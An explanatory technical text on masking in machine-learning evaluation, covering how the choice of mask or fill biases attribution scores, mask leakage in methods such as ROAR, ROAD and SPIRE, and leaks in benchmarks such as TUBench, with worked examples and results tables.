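Shapley values require thousands of partly hidden inputs, so the method of hiding could affect every score. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six methods using Qwen3-VL-4B and 100 POPE questions. The first numerical column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with every image token removed and its answers to the question alone. Perfect removal would give a divergence of zero.

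| How the image tokens were removed | Distance from text-only answers | Mean LPB, right answers | Mean LPB, wrong answers | Rank correlation with attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | 0.37 | −0.411 | +0.181 | – |
| Padding token | 1.45 | −0.467 | +0.034 | 0.986 |
| Average token | 1.38 | −0.662 | −0.154 | 0.947 |
| Tokens from a black image | 2.72 | −0.651 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
| Tokens from a grey image | 3.27 | −0.516 | −0.030 | 0.971 |
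| Tokens from a blurred image | 3.14 | −0.422 | +0.138 | 0.982 |

The attention mask came closest to removing the image. A black image was much further away, probably because the model treats it as a picture with no objects, which is evidence for "no". Blur leaves some of the original content, so its distance reflects both incomplete removal and any bias from the fill.

The last column shows that all six methods ranked the questions in almost the same order, but the average score for wrong answers was positive with three methods and negative with the other three. A researcher therefore could not treat zero as the boundary between reliance on the question and reliance on the image. Comparing scores between questions is safer than interpreting absolute scores, provided the researcher uses one method throughout.

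### Company names in financial news

Masking can also help show whether a model's answer comes from the text or from memory. Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether old headlines were good news for the companies they mention, and uses the answers to simulate share trading. If the model's training data cover what happened next, its answers may draw on that knowledge rather than the headlines. Economists call this look-ahead bias, and it makes a trading strategy seem more profitable than it could have been at the time.

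*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) compares original headlines with copies in which a program has replaced the company's name. Because headlines often shorten names, the program searches for any string whose similarity to the official name is above 80 on a measure that counts insertions and deletions. It also searches for abbreviations of names with two or more words. Other details can still identify the company, just as "the director of Jaws" identifies Spielberg. This problem is worse for large companies, because a model has probably learned more about them.

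Predictions may get worse after masking because the model had relied on hindsight, or because the mask removed useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) argues that removing identifiers can also remove information that a reader needs. An announcement that sounds neutral for most companies may signal deeper trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy, and a model can't tell the difference if it doesn't know which company is involved. In such cases the name helps determine the correct label, so masking it may not leave that label unchanged. Some newer methods also have a language model paraphrase the surrounding text, which hides the company better but is more likely to change the meaning.

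*Anonymization and Information Loss* describes a test for hindsight that doesn't need a mask. A model's training data ends on a certain date, so the model can't have learned about later events. If its scores predict share prices better before that date than after it, the difference suggests hindsight, provided nothing else about the relationship between scores and prices has changed. This is a strong assumption, because markets change. But masking relies on different assumptions, so agreement between the two tests would be more convincing than either result alone.

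### Controls for unfamiliar inputs and hidden changes

A drop in accuracy after masking reflects both the lost content and missingness bias. Random masks of the same size help to separate the two. Suppose a bird classifier scores 95%, hiding the lake lowers this to 75%, and hiding equally large areas that contain neither bird nor water lowers it to 87%. About 12 of the 20 lost points then seem to depend on the lake. The random masks should also match the lake mask in shape, since scattered squares and one solid patch can affect a network very differently. If the lake fills the whole background, the photograph has no area free of both bird and water to mask, and the researcher would have to use pictures with smaller lakes.

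Using several fills helps show whether a result depends on one of them. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white and on 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, as in natural images. If a classifier recognises ducks about equally well on all three, its score probably doesn't depend on the choice of background colour. But the cut-out's sharp outline is the same on all three and could still affect the score. The equivalent test for text compares the results of deleting a name, replacing it with [MASK] and replacing it with another plausible name.

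Researchers should record confidence as well as accuracy, and use the same controls for both. If a black shape over a baseball glove lowers the margin for "yes", placing the same shape over an empty part of the field would show how much of the drop comes from the shape alone.

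## When the mask itself gives the answer away

Masking can remove one spurious cue and create another. In the invented set of 200 reviews, 80 of the 100 that name Spielberg are positive. If a program replaces the name with [MASK] and leaves the other reviews alone, 80 of the 100 reviews that contain [MASK] are positive, so [MASK] predicts the label as well as the name did. This is mask leakage, where the presence, position or shape of the mask carries information about the label.

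The program can fix this by also masking one irrelevant word in each of the other 100 reviews.

| What the program masks | Reviews with [MASK] | Share of these that are positive | Right answers from the placeholder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Spielberg" | 100 | 80% | 160 of 200 |
| "Spielberg", and one irrelevant word in every other review | 200 | 50% | 100 of 200 |

Even then, the masks may differ in other ways. If "Steven Spielberg" becomes two placeholders and every other review has one, two placeholders in a row still suggest a positive review. So does a placeholder after "directed by", if the other reviews have theirs after "the". Using [PERSON] for the name and [MASK] for everything else would undo the fix completely. The presence, number, place and type of the masks must all be independent of the label:

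P(Y = y | M = m) = P(Y = y)

Here Y is the label and M describes all the masks in an input. In the invented set, half of the inputs with each pattern of masks should therefore be positive. Deleting the name instead of replacing it with a placeholder may still leak the label, because a broken phrase such as "directed by and starring" also shows that a name is missing.

The harm depends on whether the program also masks new reviews. If it does, the classifier still relies on Spielberg through the placeholder, and it will fail when he makes a bad film. If it doesn't, the classifier loses that cue, and it may have learned less about opinions because it could partly rely on the placeholder during training.

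*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) compares three ways of treating spurious words while a language model learns to fill in masked text. One version never masks the spurious words, one exempts an equal number of random words from masking, and one replaces the spurious words with "[unk]". All three have the same expected number of masks, so that number can't explain a difference in their results. But the "[unk]" tokens still show where the spurious words were.

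### Retraining on images with missing pixels

In images, the masked pixels can themselves form a picture. This complicates ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that Hooker, Erhan and colleagues designed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to avoid testing a network on fills it had not seen in training. They ranked the pixels of every image by attribution score, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the mean colour in both the training and the test images, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. If the highest-ranked pixels were the important ones, the new network should do badly.

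With a random 90% of the pixels missing, a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 0.5%, while retrained networks averaged 63.53%. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, with 90% of the pixels missing. Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
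| None | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Strongest edges (Sobel filter) | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Highest integrated-gradients scores | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Highest VarGrad scores, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from black, and VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary across noisy copies of the image. Removing the pixels that two common methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, so Hooker and colleagues concluded that the two methods were no better than guessing.

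Mask leakage is another possible explanation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as extra cues. With the edge filter, for example, replacing an object's edges with a flat colour may draw its outline. But leakage doesn't always keep accuracy high. VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, and the retrained networks did very badly.

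### How much the outline reveals

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated the information in the mask from the information in the visible pixels. With C as the class, M as the mask and x′ as the image after masking and filling, they wrote

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The left side is what a retrained classifier can learn about the class. The first term on the right is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and the second is what the mask reveals on its own. The last is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image.

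Suppose a classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a plain background, with each equally likely, and a grey mask exactly covers the object. Identifying the class takes one bit of information. The mask's position provides that whole bit, and the visible pixels add nothing to it. Because the grey area makes the mask easy to recover from the image, being given the mask separately would add nothing either. The equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, so the classifier can still be right every time. If a perfect fill made the hole undetectable, the mask would be new information to someone who had only the image, and the equation would become 0 = 0 + 1 − 1.

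To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The masks were black-and-white maps showing only which pixels an attribution method had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A second network, with only three layers, could identify nearly every pixel that had been replaced with the mean colour.

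The 80% figure applies to masks computed from a trained classifier's own scores. Such masks may reveal the classifier's prediction through their fine texture as well as the object's outline, so a hand-drawn outline could leak less. The leak also depends on what the mask covers. Masking the duck leaves its outline, which the classifier can use in place of the evidence the mask was supposed to remove. Masking the background leaves the same outline, but it adds little information because the duck is still visible.

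Rong and colleagues' remedy, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn the formula. Their test method, ROAD, uses this fill without retraining and took less than 1% of the time ROAR took.

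The new fill made the results more consistent. Attribution methods should rank in much the same order whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. After retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the mean colour, meaning they were essentially unrelated, and 0.61 with the new fill.

A correlation of 0.61 still leaves substantial disagreement, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found a further problem. Altering attribution maps in ways that could not add any information about the model often improved their ROAR scores. Blurrier maps tended to score better, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a map shows what the model uses. As a sensible precaution, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD alongside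 measures that remove no pixels.

### Holes that a model treats as objects

An outline can also mislead a model that was never trained on masks. VGGT reconstructs a 3D scene from several photographs. *MGOE* (Zhang and Schwertfeger, 2026) covered moving objects in 20 videos and measured how much of each hidden object's area VGGT still placed in front of the background. The table gives median percentages with ten photographs per scene.

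| Fill | Mask with the object's outline | Box around the object |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| Black | 89.1 | 15.6 |
| White | 99.0 | 56.8 |

Without a mask, the figure was 98.3%, so a tight mask in the mean colour hid nothing that affected this measure. Boxes worked much better, probably partly because they hide the object's outline. But they also cover some of the surroundings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

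Training on holes that did not match objects helped considerably. Zhang and Schwertfeger placed artificial masks over surfaces that were visible in another photograph and trained the model to recover those surfaces. With tight masks in the mean colour, the figure was 31.6%, compared with 84.0% after similar training without the artificial masks. It fell to 2.7% when the model also received the mask as a separate input.

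### SPIRE: balancing the grey boxes

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, took mask leakage into account when they designed SPIRE, a method for fixing classifiers that rely on one object to detect another. Their main example is a tennis racket detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The detector was right on 86.6% of racket photographs with people but only 41.2% of those without.

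To find such patterns, SPIRE uses photographs that contain both objects, covers one with a grey box and counts how often the prediction about the other changes. The box must not cover the object that the model is supposed to detect. In photographs of people with rackets, hiding the people changed the prediction about the racket 63% of the time. Plumb and colleagues repeated this for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. These included a negative pattern, in which a cat counted as evidence against a tie.

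The grey box itself may cause some of the changes. But across all the pairs, hiding an object changed the prediction only 10.0% of the time on average (median 7.7%), so missingness bias is unlikely to explain the whole 63%, though people often fill more of a photograph than other objects do. The gap between 86.6% and 41.2% is stronger evidence because it comes from unedited photographs.

The obvious next step would be to add the photographs with hidden people to the training data. But all of them contain rackets, so a grey box would predict a racket every time. SPIRE instead hides and adds both objects. Suppose a training set has 200 photographs, half with rackets, and 90% of the photographs with people also have rackets. SPIRE keeps the originals and makes four groups of 40 edited copies:

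- From photographs with both, it hides the people in 40 copies and the racket in 40 others.
- From photographs with neither, it pastes a racket into 40 copies and a person into 40 others.

The table compares the result with QCEC, an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random.

| Photographs containing | Original | After SPIRE | After QCEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
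| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After SPIRE, half the photographs contain rackets, whether or not they contain people. Rackets also appear in half the photographs with grey boxes and half of those with pasted objects, so neither kind of edit reveals the label. After QCEC, 62% of photographs with people contain rackets, compared with 33% of those without, so the original correlation is weaker but still there.

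SPIRE can't always achieve this balance. If only 10% of the photographs with people have rackets, it has to create more photographs with both objects and more with neither. Then every photograph with a pasted object contains a racket, and none with a grey box does.

A grey box can also help a model guess the answer when the object is rare. Only about 3% of COCO photographs contain a racket, but SPIRE adds equal numbers of grey-box photographs with and without one. A grey box therefore raises the probability of a racket from 3% to 50%, which breaks the independence rule. Plumb and colleagues chose 50% because a model that relied on the box would then be wrong as often as possible. If only 3% of the grey-box photographs contained a racket, the box would carry no information about rackets.

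On the full COCO data, SPIRE raised average precision (a measure of how well the model ranks photographs with the object above those without it) from 46.2 to 47.3 when the test gave equal weight to photographs with and without the spurious object. On the ordinary test data, average precision fell from 64.1 to 63.7. On UnRel, a data set of objects in unusual settings, it rose from 38.9 to 41.3. Both gains are modest. In a smaller tuning experiment, grey boxes did about as well as inpainting (70.4% and 70.2% accuracy), so the realism of the fill didn't seem to matter much.

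In one experiment, SPIRE greatly improved a classifier even though its masks leaked the label. The classifier had to distinguish runways from streets, and it relied on aeroplanes. Hiding a few objects can't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE covered aeroplanes with grey boxes wherever they appeared and pasted aeroplanes into all the other photographs. The grey boxes then correlated with runways as strongly as the aeroplanes had. Average precision on the balanced test still rose from 48.9 to 83.2, because each scene now appeared both with and without aeroplanes, so they no longer predicted the label, and the test photographs contained no grey boxes. If the test photographs had been masked, the leak could have raised or lowered the score.

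### Blank cells in unanswerable questions

Leakage is harder to excuse in a benchmark, because the masked inputs are the test. TUBench measures whether vision-language models recognise questions they can't answer. One subset contains questions about tables, and TUBench makes some of them unanswerable by blanking out cells.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested whether the image alone gave the answer away. They passed each image through Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the question and trained a probe, a small network that receives the model's internal features, to predict whether the question was answerable. On the 400 table questions, half of them unanswerable, the probe reached 99.67% accuracy and 100% AUROC.

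AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier, written here as a percentage. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable item gets a higher "unanswerable" score than a randomly chosen answerable one. If two unanswerable items score 0.9 and 0.6 and two answerable ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the unanswerable item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. An AUROC of 100% means that every unanswerable item scores higher than every answerable one. Accuracy can still be slightly lower because it also depends on the cutoff score the probe uses to separate the two groups.

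He and Chen ran the same kind of probe on other benchmarks. The table gives AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Benchmark and subset | How questions became unanswerable | Image only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUBench, tables | Blank cells | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| UNK-VQA, object masking | Hidden object | 64.9 | 49.3 |
| MM-UPD, missing option | Answer option removed | 49.8 | 100.0 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible question | Image and question mismatched | 84.0 | 50.0 |
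| VAD-R | No editing | 47.2 | 48.1 |

The missing-option result is the text version of the blank cells, since the question and its remaining options reveal the edit without the image. The hidden-object result is weaker evidence, partly because it comes from only 207 images. He and Chen built the VAD-R benchmark from unedited photographs and used a question-only probe to filter out questions with predictable answers.

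A successful probe doesn't prove that other models use the same cue, but it means a high score on the table questions can't show whether a model checked if the missing cell mattered. To test that, the benchmark would need answerable questions about tables with an irrelevant cell blanked out. Xu and colleagues included an equivalent control when they trained DeFacto on images with irrelevant regions hidden.

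### A seam instead of a blank patch

An edit can reveal the answer even if it leaves nothing blank. *LGCount* (D'Alessandro, Mahdavi-Amiri and Hamarneh, 2026) trained a model to count whichever objects a written instruction specified. Most training photographs contained only one kind of countable object, so the model could ignore the instruction. The simplest solution was to join two photographs, such as one of apples and one of oranges, and ask the model to count either kind.

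But the join leaves a visible seam where the objects to be counted begin or end, so the model can count whatever is on one side of it without learning to tell the objects apart. D'Alessandro and colleagues therefore also generated a scene with one kind of object, had an image editor replace only the objects, and combined parts of the two versions. The container, lighting and background then match across the join. The edited part may still carry faint traces of the editor, so the model may still have a cue to where the join is.

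### Content that survives the mask

The opposite fault is hiding too little. A program may mask "Spielberg" in every review and balance the placeholders perfectly, but leave "his best since E.T." in place. Suppose 60 of the 100 reviews that name him also mention one of his other films, and 48 of those 60 are positive. If no other review mentions those films, a classifier that answers "positive" when it finds such a title and "negative" otherwise gets 136 of the 200 reviews right, compared with 100 by guessing.

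Pronouns cause the same problem when the cue is a person's gender, because masking "actress" leaves "she". Unmasked synonyms matter most when the mask is meant to remove the words that determine the label. "This Spielberg film was [MASK], and I loved it" is still positive because of "loved", so training a model not to answer "positive" would be a mistake. In a test, answering "positive" would look like reliance on "Spielberg" even though the remaining text supports that answer.

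Masking an object in an image may leave its shadow or reflection visible. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) gives an example in which a program removed a woman from a picture, but her shadow lay partly outside the mask. The program's last step restores everything outside the mask, so it restored that part of the shadow. A duck's reflection in the lake could survive in the same way. Objects that appear together cause a related problem. Hiding the tennis players leaves the net and the court, which may predict a racket just as well. CSST's rule for overlapping boxes deals with a similar problem.

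A larger mask catches more of these remnants, but it also removes more of the content that should stay visible.

Information can survive inside a network as well. *Inference Dynamics* compares a classifier's internal values for a photograph with those for a copy that lacks one cue. At one layer at a time, it replaces the values at the cue's original location with those from the copy, and measures

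W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the lake and 5 without it. W is 0.9 if replacing the values at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, and 0.1 if replacing them at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7. The paper found that the cue's effects first spread to other locations and W fell at later layers. Masking the lake's location late in the network may therefore do little, because the rest of the network has already used the lake.

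### Checks for leaks and remnants

The most direct check for leakage is to train a classifier on the masks alone. For images, it receives only the black-and-white shapes. For text, it receives the placeholders in their original positions, with every visible word replaced by the same neutral token. If only Spielberg's name has a placeholder, this classifier can reach 80% accuracy on the invented reviews. With matched masks, it should score about 50% on new reviews. A high score proves that there is a leak, but there may still be one if the score is low. The check also misses seams and traces of editing, so a second network should be trained to distinguish edited regions from untouched ones.

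Masking both classes alike works best when their masks come from the same source. For example, a program can apply the outline of the duck in one photograph to a randomly chosen photograph from either class. The outline then gives no information about the image it covers, but it no longer fits the object there. Such masks can serve as a control or supplement masks that do fit in the training data.

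Varying the mask's shape weakens the link between its outline and the object it covers. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) widens the mask, replaces it with the smallest enclosing rectangle, or adds a random shape. A rectangle still reveals the object's size, position and proportions, so a tall box may suggest a giraffe. Varying the fill similarly prevents one colour from becoming a reliable sign of a mask, provided each fill is equally common in every class.

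The content left after masking needs a different check, in which a classifier predicts what the mask hid, using only the masked inputs. In the invented set, it would predict which reviews had named Spielberg. The masks have to be matched first, or the placeholder would give away the answer. If the classifier still does better than chance on new reviews, the words it weights most heavily, such as "E.T.", are candidates for the next mask.
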